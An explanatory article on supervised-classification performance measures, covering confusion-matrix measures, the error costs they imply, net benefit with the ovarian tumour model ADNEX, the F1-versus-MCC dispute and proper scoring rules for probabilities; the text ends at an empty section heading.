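# Performance measures and loss functions in supervised learning, and what happens when a chosen measure is optimised

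## How a classifier is scored against known labels

In supervised classification, a computer program learns from cases whose class is already known, then assigns new cases to a class. The rule that assigns a case to a class is called a classifier. Banks use classifiers to separate fraudulent card payments from legitimate ones, hospitals to separate diseased patients from healthy ones, and email providers to separate spam from other email. The data on a case seldom separate the classes completely, so nearly every classifier makes errors, and people choosing between two classifiers want a number that sums up how well each one does. A performance measure is such a number, computed from a classifier's outputs and the known classes. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, define 26 of them for two-class problems alone.

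By convention, the class the user is looking for, such as fraud or disease, is the positive class, and the other is the negative class. The share of cases in the positive class is the prevalence.

### Labels, scores and thresholds

Every case in the data has a label, the recorded class that training and testing both treat as correct, even when it is wrong. For example, a bank may label a payment fraudulent only if the cardholder disputes it. A theft that the cardholder never noticed is then labelled "legitimate", and a classifier that flags it as fraud is scored as wrong.

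Most classifiers first compute a score for a case, then assign the case to the positive class if its score reaches a threshold. The score may be an estimated probability, or it may be only a distance from a dividing line, which ranks the cases but has no further meaning. *Performance Measures for Binary Classification* (Berrar, 2024) gives an example with ten cases, five of them positive. The positive cases have scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.25, and the negative cases have scores of 0.75, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. With these scores fixed, a threshold between 0.50 and 0.60 puts four cases in the positive class, three of them correctly, and misses two positives. A threshold just below 0.50 adds one more positive and no negatives. Including the fifth positive requires lowering the threshold to 0.25, which also adds two negatives, for a total of three.

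The effect is as large on bigger samples. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) applied five common threshold rules to one set of synthetic scores for 2,000 test cases, 10% of them positive. Depending on the rule, the classifier caught between 78% and 95% of the positive cases, while the share of its positive calls that were correct ranged from 70% down to 35%. Many users leave the threshold at the default of 0.5. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), that default is appropriate when the two classes are about equally common and the two kinds of error are about equally serious, conditions that very few fraud problems meet.

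### Training loss and performance measure

A learning algorithm sets a classifier's internal parameters to minimise the training loss, which is a function of the classifier's errors on a set of labelled cases called the training set. Success on the training set is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on other cases. The textbook chapter *7.1 Learning Issues* illustrates this with two learners. Learner P assumes that the negative cases in the training set are the only negatives, and classifies everything else as positive. Learner N assumes that the positive cases in the training set are the only positives, and classifies everything else as negative. Both classify the whole training set correctly, but they disagree about every other case.

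Practitioners hold back part of the labelled data from training as a test set and compute the performance measure on it. Because the test cases are new to the classifier, the result is what *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) calls a "relatively unbiased estimate" of how the classifier will do on other new cases.

The training loss and the performance measure are usually different functions. Berrar explains that practitioners rarely train on the 0-1 loss, which counts misclassified cases and so amounts to the error rate, because it is not convex and not differentiable everywhere, which makes it hard to minimise. A small change in the parameters mostly leaves the count unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them. Practitioners instead minimise a smoother function, most often the log loss (also known as cross-entropy), which grows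 as the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class shrinks. *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance* (2026) describes it as frequent practice in machine learning to train models on a probabilistic loss but judge them by a count, assigning each case to its most probable class and discarding the probabilities.

### The chain from goal to sample

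Several substitutions separate the figure in a results table from the bank's goal, which is to lose less money to thieves without declining too many honest customers' payments. Nobody can observe that result in a single payment, so the bank works with labels instead. It picks a performance measure to summarise thousands of comparisons between outputs and labels in one figure, but the algorithm minimises a training loss that differs from this measure. Both the loss and the measure are computed on a finite sample of past payments, although the bank cares about future ones. A good figure is evidence about the goal only if every one of these substitutions is sound.

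Statisticians understand the link between sample and population best. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe it with two quantities. For a classifier f and a function ℓ that compares an output with a label, the empirical error is the average over the n cases of the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ holds the facts about case i and yᵢ is its label. The expected error is the average over the whole population from which the cases came,

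R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test cases are independent of the classifier, so none of them were used to train it, if they are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough of them. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a classifier that gets 38 of 40 cases right, which is an accuracy of 95% with a 95% confidence interval from 83.5% to 98.6%. With 3,800 right out of 4,000, the accuracy is the same but the interval narrows to between 94.3% and 95.6%.

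These conditions only justify conclusions about the expected error. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a policymaker who picks a weather model for its benchmark score is justified only if the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions people base on the forecasts, and no amount of test data establishes this. Likewise, testing on a million payments will not correct a wrong label, or a measure that weighs errors in a way the bank would reject on reflection. The conditions also do not cover what happens once people start working to raise the score. Goodhart's law describes this situation, claiming that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

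### The four counts and the measures built on them

Once a threshold is set, every test case falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive case that the classifier classifies as positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive case that it classifies as negative. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a negative case that it classifies as positive, and a true negative (TN) is a negative case that it classifies as negative. The confusion matrix is the two-by-two table of the number of cases in each group.

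Hand and colleagues give an example in which the counts give a different impression from the headline figure. A classifier correctly identifies 99% of fraudulent card payments and 99% of legitimate ones, and about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. For 100,000 payments, the approximate counts are as follows.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | TP = 99 | FP = 999 | 1,098 |
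| Not flagged | FN = 1 | TN = 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

People mostly report six measures from such a table. The last column gives their values for a rule that flags nothing.

| Measure | Formula | The classifier | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 99% | 100% |
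| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 9% | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.17 | 0 |
| MCC | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0.30 | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. The classifier makes 1,000 errors in 100,000 payments, while a rule that flags nothing makes only 100, so the rule has higher accuracy despite being useless. The same problem can occur when positives are common, although it is usually attributed to their rarity. Hand and colleagues also describe a population in which 45% to 49% of people are sick in every group that a doctor could distinguish using the available facts. Declaring everyone healthy then gives the highest possible accuracy, over 50%, but finds none of the sick.

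Sensitivity is the share of frauds that the classifier catches, and specificity is the share of legitimate payments that it does not flag. Each is calculated from one column of the confusion matrix. This pair is preferred in medicine. Neither figure changes when fraud becomes rarer or more common, as long as the classifier performs as well as before within each class. However, the two figures can be based on very different numbers of cases. The test set has 100,000 payments but only 100 frauds, and a 95% interval for a sensitivity of 99 out of 100, by the Wilson method that Baygin and colleagues use, runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%.

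Precision is the share of flagged payments, the top row of the table, that are fraudulent. Here it is only 9%. Of the 1,098 flagged payments, 999 are legitimate, so the bank's investigators spend most of their effort on legitimate payments, and most of the customers they trouble are honest. Precision can be this low even with a specificity of 99%, because legitimate payments so outnumber frauds that 1% of them is more than 99% of the frauds. If the test set had contained as many frauds as legitimate payments, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced a precision of 99%. In a calculation by Baygin and colleagues, with sensitivity held at 80% and specificity at 90%, precision fell from 0.889 to 0.008 as prevalence fell from one half to one in a thousand. They point out that sensitivity and specificity rarely stay fixed when the proportions of real classes shift, but the arithmetic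 alone is reason enough to distrust a precision reported without its prevalence.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the two measures that people who build search engines favour. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller value, so when one is 0.09 and the other is 0.99, F1 is 0.17, while the ordinary average would be 0.54. The formula leaves out true negatives. This makes sense for document search, where a search engine's score should not improve because it ignored millions of irrelevant documents, but it can mislead elsewhere. Baygin and colleagues held the other three counts fixed (TP 90, FN 10, FP 10) and raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.900 throughout, even though the classifier with 0 true negatives had got every negative wrong. F1 also depends on which class the analyst names as positive. If "legitimate" is the positive class, the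 fraud classifier's F1 rises from 0.17 to 0.995 with the same decisions.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between labels and predicted classes, both coded as 0 and 1. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association and 1 means perfect agreement. It uses all four counts, and swapping the names of the classes leaves it unchanged. In the experiment with growing numbers of true negatives, it rose from −0.100 to 0.899. For the fraud classifier it is about 0.30, well below what "99% correct" suggests. If a classifier flags nothing, both MCC and precision are undefined because their formulas give zero divided by zero. Baygin and colleagues found that scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, still returns 0 for MCC in this case, and returns 0, 1 or "not a number" for precision, depending on a setting.

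### Two quantities, one number

The confusion matrix has four entries, but on a fixed test set only two of them are free to vary. The set contains 100 fraudulent payments whatever the classifier does, so TP + FN = 100. It contains 99,900 legitimate ones, so FP + TN = 99,900. Anyone who knows TP and FP can fill in the rest by subtraction. In the terms of Hand and colleagues, the matrix has two degrees of freedom, and an analyst may choose which two quantities to describe it with. Sensitivity and specificity will do. If π is the prevalence, the other measures follow from them, for instance

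accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity,

precision = π × sensitivity / (π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

F1 then follows from precision and sensitivity, and MCC from the counts.

Readers can use this fact to check other people's results. When a paper reports three measures on a test set of known composition, one is redundant and may be inconsistent with the other two. Baygin and colleagues consider a plausible-looking report with 50 positive and 150 negative cases, a sensitivity of 0.8400, a specificity of 0.9400 and an accuracy of 0.9133. The sensitivity and specificity imply 42 true positives and 141 true negatives, which give an accuracy of 0.9150, so no confusion matrix yields the reported combination. The check works only if the figures come from a single test set, because averages over several test sets can fail it even when nobody has made a mistake.

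Any formula that combines the two free quantities into a single number fixes how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. If the bank switched to a stricter classifier, it might catch only 80 of the 100 frauds but raise only 20 false alarms instead of 999. Accuracy would then rise from 99.00% to 99.96%, F1 from 0.17 to 0.80, and MCC from 0.30 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Whether the stricter classifier scores better or worse therefore depends on the measure, even though all four measures are computed from the same counts.

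The ranking reverses because the measures weigh false alarms against caught frauds differently. Moving from the stricter classifier back to the original one catches 19 more frauds but raises 979 more false alarms, about 52 for each extra fraud. Under accuracy, one additional false alarm cancels one additional fraud caught, so the original classifier scores lower. Under balanced accuracy, it takes 999 false alarms to cancel one fraud caught, because the test set contains 999 times as many legitimate payments as frauds, so the original classifier scores higher. The rate under F1 varies with the score. At the original classifier's F1 of 0.17, one more fraud caught offsets about 11 false alarms, and this number falls towards one as F1 approaches 1.

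Such disagreements also occur on real data. Hand and colleagues trained four standard types of classifier on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures, and the order changed, sometimes radically, with the measure. They expect little from further experiments like this. Measures that capture different things should disagree, and agreement between two of them on some collection of data sets is no reason to use either.

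*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* takes a mathematical approach to choosing a measure. It lists properties that a good measure should have and proves that some of them cannot hold together. The family of measures it proposes, which includes MCC, has all but one of the properties. Hand and colleagues doubt that a property can be desirable regardless of the application. Treating the two classes equally suits a system that tells a spoken "yes" from a spoken "no", but it is wrong for fraud detection, where the two errors have quite different consequences. They argue that the choice must depend on the aims of the application, which seems right but leaves open whose aims those are. The analyst who picks the measure, the bank that bears the losses and the customer whose card is blocked may each weigh a false alarm differently. Somebody has to decide how many blocked payments one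 prevented theft is worth, because the confusion matrix does not contain that figure.

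## The error costs that accuracy, F1 and similar measures assume

If the bank puts a price on a false alarm and on a missed theft, it can use those prices to determine which payments to flag and to compare classifiers by what their errors cost. It can also run the same calculation backwards to find the prices it implicitly assumes when it picks a classifier by accuracy, F1 or another common measure.

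### From two costs to one threshold

Let a false positive cost A and a false negative cost B, and let correct decisions cost nothing. A payment has a true probability p of being fraudulent. Flagging it is a mistake only if it is legitimate, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × A. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is fraudulent, so the expected cost of that is p × B. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × A ≤ p × B, which rearranges to

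p ≥ A / (A + B) = c.

The cost ratio is c. If the two errors cost the same, c is 1/2. If a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/11, so the bank should flag any payment with at least about a 9% chance of being fraudulent. In general, a false negative costs (1 − c)/c times as much as a false positive. Doubling both costs leaves c unchanged.

Correct decisions usually have costs too. For example, investigating a payment costs the same whether or not it turns out to be a theft. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, account for this with Angstrom's 1922 model of weather warnings. Precautions cost C whether or not a storm comes, and being unprepared for a storm costs L. Even with perfect forecasts, precautions would cost C before every storm, so missing a storm adds only L − C, while a needless precaution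 adds C. These excess costs sum to L, so the cost ratio is C/L. Hand and colleagues list a measure for card fraud with the same structure, in which each flagged payment costs one investigation and each missed fraud costs as much as k investigations. A bank with these costs should flag a payment when its probability of fraud is at least 1/k.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the bank compares the classifier's score with c. Flores and colleagues prove that c is still the best threshold if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 10% of payments with a score of 0.1 are fraudulent. The rule also assumes that the bank can decide about each payment separately. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds can't do this, since admitting one patient may mean refusing another, so its threshold depends on the number of beds as well as on the error costs. The rule also uses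 the same two error costs for every case. If large thefts cost the bank more than small ones, it needs a lower threshold for large payments.

### Regret

Regret is the expected cost of a classifier's errors compared with perfect decisions, after rescaling the two costs so that they add up to one. For n cases,

R = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n.

Hand and colleagues call the same quantity the weighted error rate. When c = 1/2, it is half the share of cases that the classifier gets wrong, and therefore

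accuracy = 1 − 2R.

Ranking classifiers by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by regret with equal costs for false positives and false negatives. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill and needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Under Angstrom's model, a cost ratio of 1/2 implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. Some patients might agree, but reporting accuracy does not involve asking them.

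The fraud classifier described earlier raised 999 false alarms and missed one of the 100 frauds. Flagging nothing would miss all 100. If a false alarm costs A and a missed fraud costs B, the classifier costs less when 999A + B < 100B, so a missed fraud must cost more than 999/99, or about 10, times as much as a false alarm. Equivalently, the cost ratio c = A/(A + B) must be below 99/1,098, or about 9%, which is the classifier's precision. For any test set, using a classifier costs less than flagging nothing exactly when the classifier's precision exceeds c.

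The comparison changes again when the bank has other options. The next table gives the total cost of errors on the 100,000 payments, in units of one false alarm. It includes the stricter classifier, which caught 80 frauds and raised 20 false alarms.

| A missed fraud costs as much as | 1 false alarm | 5 false alarms | 20 false alarms | 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 100 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
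| Stricter classifier | 40 | 120 | 420 | 2,020 |
| Original classifier | 1,000 | 1,004 | 1,019 | 1,099 |
| Flag everything | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 | 99,900 |

If a missed fraud costs as much as 20 false alarms, the original classifier costs about half as much as doing nothing, but the stricter one costs less than half as much as the original. The original becomes the cheapest of the four only when a missed fraud costs more than about 52 false alarms, which is how many it raises for each extra fraud it catches. A bank that compared the original only with doing nothing could therefore adopt the wrong classifier whenever a missed fraud costs between 10 and 52 false alarms.

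### The thresholds that other measures imply

Someone who picks a threshold to maximise a measure also acts on a cost ratio, even without having one in mind. The ratio can be found by working out which cases should be called positive to maximise the measure's expected value when the true probabilities are known. For accuracy, these are the cases with a probability of at least 1/2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a test set has n cases and prevalence π, so that πn cases are positive and (1 − π)n are negative. If a case has probability p of being positive, calling it positive adds p/(πn) to the expected sensitivity, and calling it negative adds (1 − p)/((1 − π)n) to the expected specificity. The first gain is at least as large as the second when p ≥ π, so the threshold is the prevalence. The Youden index has the same threshold because it equals twice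 the balanced accuracy minus one. In the fraud data, this means flagging any payment with at least a one in 1,000 chance of being fraudulent, which matches the earlier result that balanced accuracy weights one missed fraud as heavily as 999 false alarms. If fraud became twice as common, that number would roughly halve, even though the bank would lose as much as before on each theft.

The threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest attainable F1, or F*/2. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of actual positives plus the number of cases called positive. Calling one more case positive, with probability p of being right, therefore adds 2p to the expected numerator, 2TP, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if the ratio of the two additions, 2p, is greater than the current F1. If we call cases positive in order from the most probable to the least, F1 stops rising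 when p falls to half of the F1 reached so far, and that F1 is F*.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this by dividing the scores into thin slices and comparing the F1 from labelling a slice positive with the F1 from labelling it negative. Their theorem also covers scores that aren't probabilities. For these, a case should be labelled positive if the ratio of positive to negative cases at its score is at least TP/(TP + FP + FN), calculated for the classifier with the highest F1.

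The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best attainable F1, so it cannot exceed 1/2 and it rises as the classifier improves. If a bank improved its classifier so that the best attainable F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.80, maximising F1 would move the threshold from 10% to 40%. The bank would go from treating a missed theft as nine times as bad as a false alarm to treating it as one and a half times as bad, although the behaviour of customers and thieves had not changed. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the threshold depends on the costs alone. They also show that the best decision for one case depends on the other cases in its batch. A case with a probability of 0.1 should be called positive if no other case in its batch has a higher probability. In a large batch where every other case has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold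 is about 1/3, so the same case should be called negative.

The consequences are odd when the classifier knows nothing. Suppose it assigns the prevalence π to every case, and the analyst has to decide how many of the n cases to call positive. If the analyst calls m of them positive, the expected number of true positives is mπ and the expected F1 is

2mπ / (nπ + m).

This increases with m, so F1 is highest when the analyst calls every case positive, where it equals 2π/(1 + π). That is 0.002 for a prevalence of one in 1,000, 0.18 for 10%, 0.67 for 50% and 0.95 for 90%. An F1 of 0.67 may therefore reflect real skill when prevalence is 10%, but at 50% the analyst can reach it by calling every case positive.

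Lipton and colleagues found a practical case of the problem in software that tags biomedical articles with any of 26,853 subject terms. A common way to score such software is macro F1, the average of the F1 values for each term. If the software has lost the information it needs to recognise a rare term, it gets an F1 of zero for that term by never using it, but slightly more than zero by attaching it to every article. Maximising macro F1 therefore leads the software to apply rare terms frequently, even though most of those tags would be wrong.

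The argument for F1 extends to other measures. Koyejo, Natarajan, Ravikumar and Dhillon proved in 2014 that, under mild conditions, any measure that is a ratio of two linear functions of the confusion matrix is highest when cases are called positive above a single probability threshold. With TP and FP as shares of all cases and the prevalence fixed, such a measure has the form

G = (a₀ + a₁TP + a₂FP) / (b₀ + b₁TP + b₂FP).

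If G* is its highest attainable value, comparing the additions to the top and bottom as before gives the threshold

(G*b₂ − a₂) / (a₁ − a₂ − G*(b₁ − b₂)).

For accuracy and balanced accuracy, b₁ and b₂ are zero, so G* drops out and the threshold is the same for good and bad classifiers. For F1, a₁ is 2, a₂ is 0 and both b₁ and b₂ are 1, so the threshold is again G*/2. For precision, a₁ is 1 instead of 2 and the threshold is G*, so maximising precision means calling only the surest cases positive and missing the other positives. MCC falls outside this family because its denominator has a square root, but it also implies a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, as the dispute over it will show.

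### Net benefit and the ovarian tumour model

Doctors who develop prediction models have a measure that starts from the costs. Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives after converting them to the same unit:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t),

where t is the threshold, which the analyst sets equal to the cost ratio. The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive.

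Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation, suited to cancer, and a conservative one. A common recommendation is to perform the advanced operation if the probability is at least 10%. At that threshold, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the surgeon accepts up to nine needless advanced operations for each cancer treated. This is the limit for patients near the threshold, and the average over all patients is much better. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, ADNEX put 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours above 10%. Its net benefit was

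414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443.

The figure means little without a comparison to the alternatives. Giving nobody the advanced operation has a net benefit of zero. Giving it to everyone treats all 434 cancers but needlessly operates on 460 women, for a net benefit of 0.428. ADNEX's net benefit is 0.014 higher, equivalent to treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more needless operations. The margin is small because almost half the women have cancer and each missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, so operating on everyone is already a good policy. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spares 296 women a needless operation but misses 20 cancers, which offset 180 of the 296 operations avoided.

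Net benefit and regret rank classifiers in the same order at a given cost ratio. Flores and colleagues show that

net benefit = π − R/(1 − c),

so on a fixed test set the classifier with the lower regret always has the higher net benefit. What net benefit adds is a scale in treated cases, and a custom of comparing the model with treating everyone and treating nobody.

Doctors rarely agree on a single threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range for the ADNEX model from 5% (accepting 19 needless operations per cancer treated) to 40% (accepting 1.5). A decision curve accommodates this disagreement by plotting net benefit against the threshold. Across that range, the curve for ADNEX lay above the curves for operating on everyone and on nobody, so clinicians who weigh needless operations differently could still agree that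 the model improves on both. The prevalence in this group was 49%, so choosing the threshold with the Youden index would have treated a missed cancer as about as bad as one needless operation. That corresponds to a threshold of about 50%, which is higher than any these clinicians considered reasonable.

The same data show what can happen to accuracy, F1 and MCC when a model's probabilities improve. ADNEX underestimated the risk in these women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it by fitting a curve that converts its estimates into better ones, then applied the 10% threshold again.

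| At the 10% threshold | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| MCC | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Based on the percentages, the recalibrated model found about 13 more cancers and caused about 105 more needless operations, or roughly eight for each additional cancer found. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine needless operations, this is a slight improvement. Accuracy still falls by ten points, because the model makes 92 more errors in total.

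Van Calster and colleagues say the fall in most such measures shows that the measures can penalise a model for having more accurate probabilities. The figures support this, but they don't show that recalibration helped patients much. The gain of 0.001 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate (95% interval 0.411 to 0.475 before recalibration), and the researchers recalibrated and tested the model on the same women. When they searched for the threshold with the lowest total cost at nine to one, they found 6% before recalibration and 15% after, rather than the theoretical 10%. This suggests that even data from several hundred patients can locate the best threshold only roughly.

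### The dispute over F1 and MCC

Statisticians agree on this arithmetic but disagree about which measures researchers should report. In *Comment on “Using genomic data and machine learning to predict antibiotic resistance”* (2025), Chicco and Jurman object to a tutorial by Faye Orcales and colleagues that teaches students to use accuracy, precision, recall and F1. They want the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to replace accuracy and F1, as they had already argued in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (2020).

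In one of Chicco and Jurman's examples, a classifier labels every case positive when nine are positive and one is negative. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.947, which equals 2π/(1 + π), the F1 from labelling every case positive without using any information about the cases, at a prevalence π of 90%. MCC is undefined, which they consider a useful warning. In another example, a classifier has 90 true positives, 4 false negatives, 5 false positives and 1 true negative. It gets five of the six negatives wrong, yet its accuracy is 0.91 and its F1 is 0.952. Its MCC is 0.135, close to the 0 expected from guessing.

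Chicco and Jurman (2023) give the general argument behind these examples in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. MCC is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value (the share of negative calls that are correct) are all high. The square of MCC is (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1), and neither factor can exceed 1. If MCC is 0.9, the product is 0.81, so each factor, and therefore each of the four rates, must be at least 0.81. High accuracy or a high F1 does not guarantee that all four rates are high. A reader who knows nothing about how a classifier will be used therefore has good reason to be impressed by a high MCC.

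A low or middling MCC is harder to interpret, because some useful classifiers have one poor rate that does little harm. The original fraud classifier has an MCC of 0.30 because its precision is only 9%, while the stricter one has an MCC of 0.80. Yet if a missed fraud costs as much as 100 false alarms, the original classifier's errors cost about half as much as the stricter one's. MCC also implies a relative cost for the two kinds of error. In its effect on MCC, catching one more fraud offsets about 21 additional false alarms for the original classifier and about one and a half for the stricter one. This ratio changes with the classifier's performance, as it does for F1, so analysts who choose MCC to avoid specifying error costs are still assuming some.

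Chicco and Jurman, who support MCC, acknowledge that it is not a "silver bullet". *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) makes exceptions for data with unrepresentative prevalence and for comparisons between classifiers on different data sets. These exceptions are common. For example, when positives are rare, researchers often build test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives. On such a test set, the fraud classifier's MCC would be 0.98 instead of 0.30.

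Hand and colleagues want the measure to follow from the aims of the application, and they object that people have carried F1 from document search, where it originated, into fields with different aims. They don't consider its omission of true negatives a flaw in itself. Lipton and colleagues mention its use in classifying tumours as benign or malignant, where both kinds of error do considerable harm. Hand and colleagues add that F1 is a harmonic mean of two probabilities but is not itself a probability, so a value of 0.8 has no direct meaning.

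F1 is easiest to defend in tasks where true negatives don't matter, as in document search, or can't be counted. A radiologist looking for lesions on a scan, for example, can't count the places without one. Van Calster and colleagues, who otherwise advise against F1, make no claim about such tasks. A user who cares more about recall than precision can use the weighted version, Fβ, with β above 1. This lowers the threshold from F*/2 to Fβ*/(1 + β²), where Fβ* is the best attainable value of the weighted measure. However, the threshold still depends on how good the classifier is, so choosing β sets a preference between precision and recall but not the relative cost of false positives and false negatives.

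When researchers match the measure to the problem, they could also pick one that makes performance look better, a risk Hand and colleagues acknowledge by quoting a warning from Parker. A universal standard such as MCC would remove that freedom. Hand and colleagues instead ask researchers to report their criteria for choosing a measure and explain how it fits their aims. An explanation written after the results are in offers little protection, because with 26 measures to choose from, researchers can usually find a plausible justification. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the study protocol in advance, which addresses the problem more directly.

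Decision analysts object to both F1 and MCC. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures on two requirements: a measure should give the true probabilities the best expected score, and it should either describe statistical performance alone or account properly for the costs of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both, while MCC failed the first. Their strongest argument is that researchers who don't state the relative costs of errors let a formula set them. If researchers do state these costs, a patient or a bank customer can at least challenge them.

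The usual objection is that nobody knows how many false positives to accept for each true positive. Doctors who prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer have no agreed risk threshold, and Flores and colleagues cite recommendations of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. These correspond to accepting about 59, 49 and 32 needless treatments for each woman who would have developed cancer. Even so, this range excludes nearly all possible ratios, including the one-to-one ratio that accuracy assumes. If one model has the higher net benefit everywhere between 1.66% and 3%, the doctors can choose it without agreeing on a threshold. If the models' net benefit curves cross within the range, the doctors must agree on a threshold or average over the range, a method that belongs with the scoring of probabilities. Either way, somebody has to choose the range. Clinicians chose it for ADNEX, and women facing the operation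 might have chosen a different one.

The objection has more force for the students in the antibiotic tutorial, who are learning to classify bacterial samples and have no patient to treat. Chicco and Jurman advise them to report sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value alongside MCC, which all sides should accept. With sensitivity, specificity and the prevalence, a reader can calculate the regret at any cost ratio and ignore the MCC. But these figures describe only the errors made at the students' threshold, and a reader with different costs would want a different threshold. To serve that reader too, the students would have to publish the classifier's probabilities, which would need to be good at every threshold a reader might choose.

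## Scoring predicted probabilities

An analyst can score a classifier's probabilities directly, before anyone has picked a threshold. Suppose a classifier reports a probability q that a payment is fraudulent, and y is 1 if the payment turns out to be fraudulent and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common scores for that payment are

Brier score = (q − y)²,

log loss = −log q if y = 1, and −log(1 − q) if y = 0.

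The analyst averages either score over the test cases, and lower is better. Treating the classifier's scores in Berrar's ten-case example as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.192 and a log loss of 0.553. Reporting 0.5 for every case would give 0.25 and 0.693. The two measures differ most on confident errors. A fraudulent payment with a reported fraud probability of 1% has a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 0.01%, the Brier score would barely change, but the log loss would double to 9.2.

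### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose the true probability is p and the classifier reports q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected score. An error of ε adds ε² to the expected score (Hoessly, 2026, *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*). Expected log loss is also lowest at q = p, because its slope, −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), is negative when q is below p, zero at p and positive above it.

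Mean absolute error, the average distance between q and y, looks like a harmless alternative, but its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

The expected error is a straight-line function of the reported probability q, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. If the true probability is 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected error of 0.18, while reporting zero gives 0.10. A developer who minimised this measure would report 0 for every probability below one half and 1 for every probability above it. A bank that wants to flag payments with at least a 9% chance of fraud could not use these reports to do so, because a 5% chance and a 20% chance would both be reported as 0.

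Van Calster and colleagues call a measure strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve its best expected value, as with the Brier score and log loss. They call it semi-proper if other probabilities can tie with the true ones, and improper if other probabilities can do better. Net benefit at a 10% threshold is semi-proper, because estimates of 11% and 90% both lead to an operation. Accuracy is semi-proper at a threshold of 0.5 but improper at 10%. This is how the ovarian tumour model ADNEX could lose ten points of accuracy when its probabilities and all its strictly proper measures improved.

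Strict propriety applies to expected scores, so a worse model can still score better by luck on a small test set. It also doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts is preferable. In an example that Hoessly repeats, an event has a 10% chance of happening, one model reports 0% and another reports 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.1125, so the model that reports 0% scores better, even though its expected log loss is infinite.

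Even perfect probabilities have an expected Brier score above zero unless every outcome is certain, because the p(1 − p) term remains. Hoessly compares populations in which half the people have the event. The best possible expected score is 0.25 if everyone's risk is 50%, about 0.17 if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and zero if everyone's risk is either 0 or 100%. A Brier score of 0.17 could therefore reflect perfect probabilities in one hospital and poor ones in another, even at the same prevalence. The scaled Brier score removes only the effect of prevalence. It is one minus the ratio of the model's score to the score from predicting the prevalence for everyone. For the ten cases it is 1 − 0.192/0.25, or 0.23.

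### The decisions behind a score

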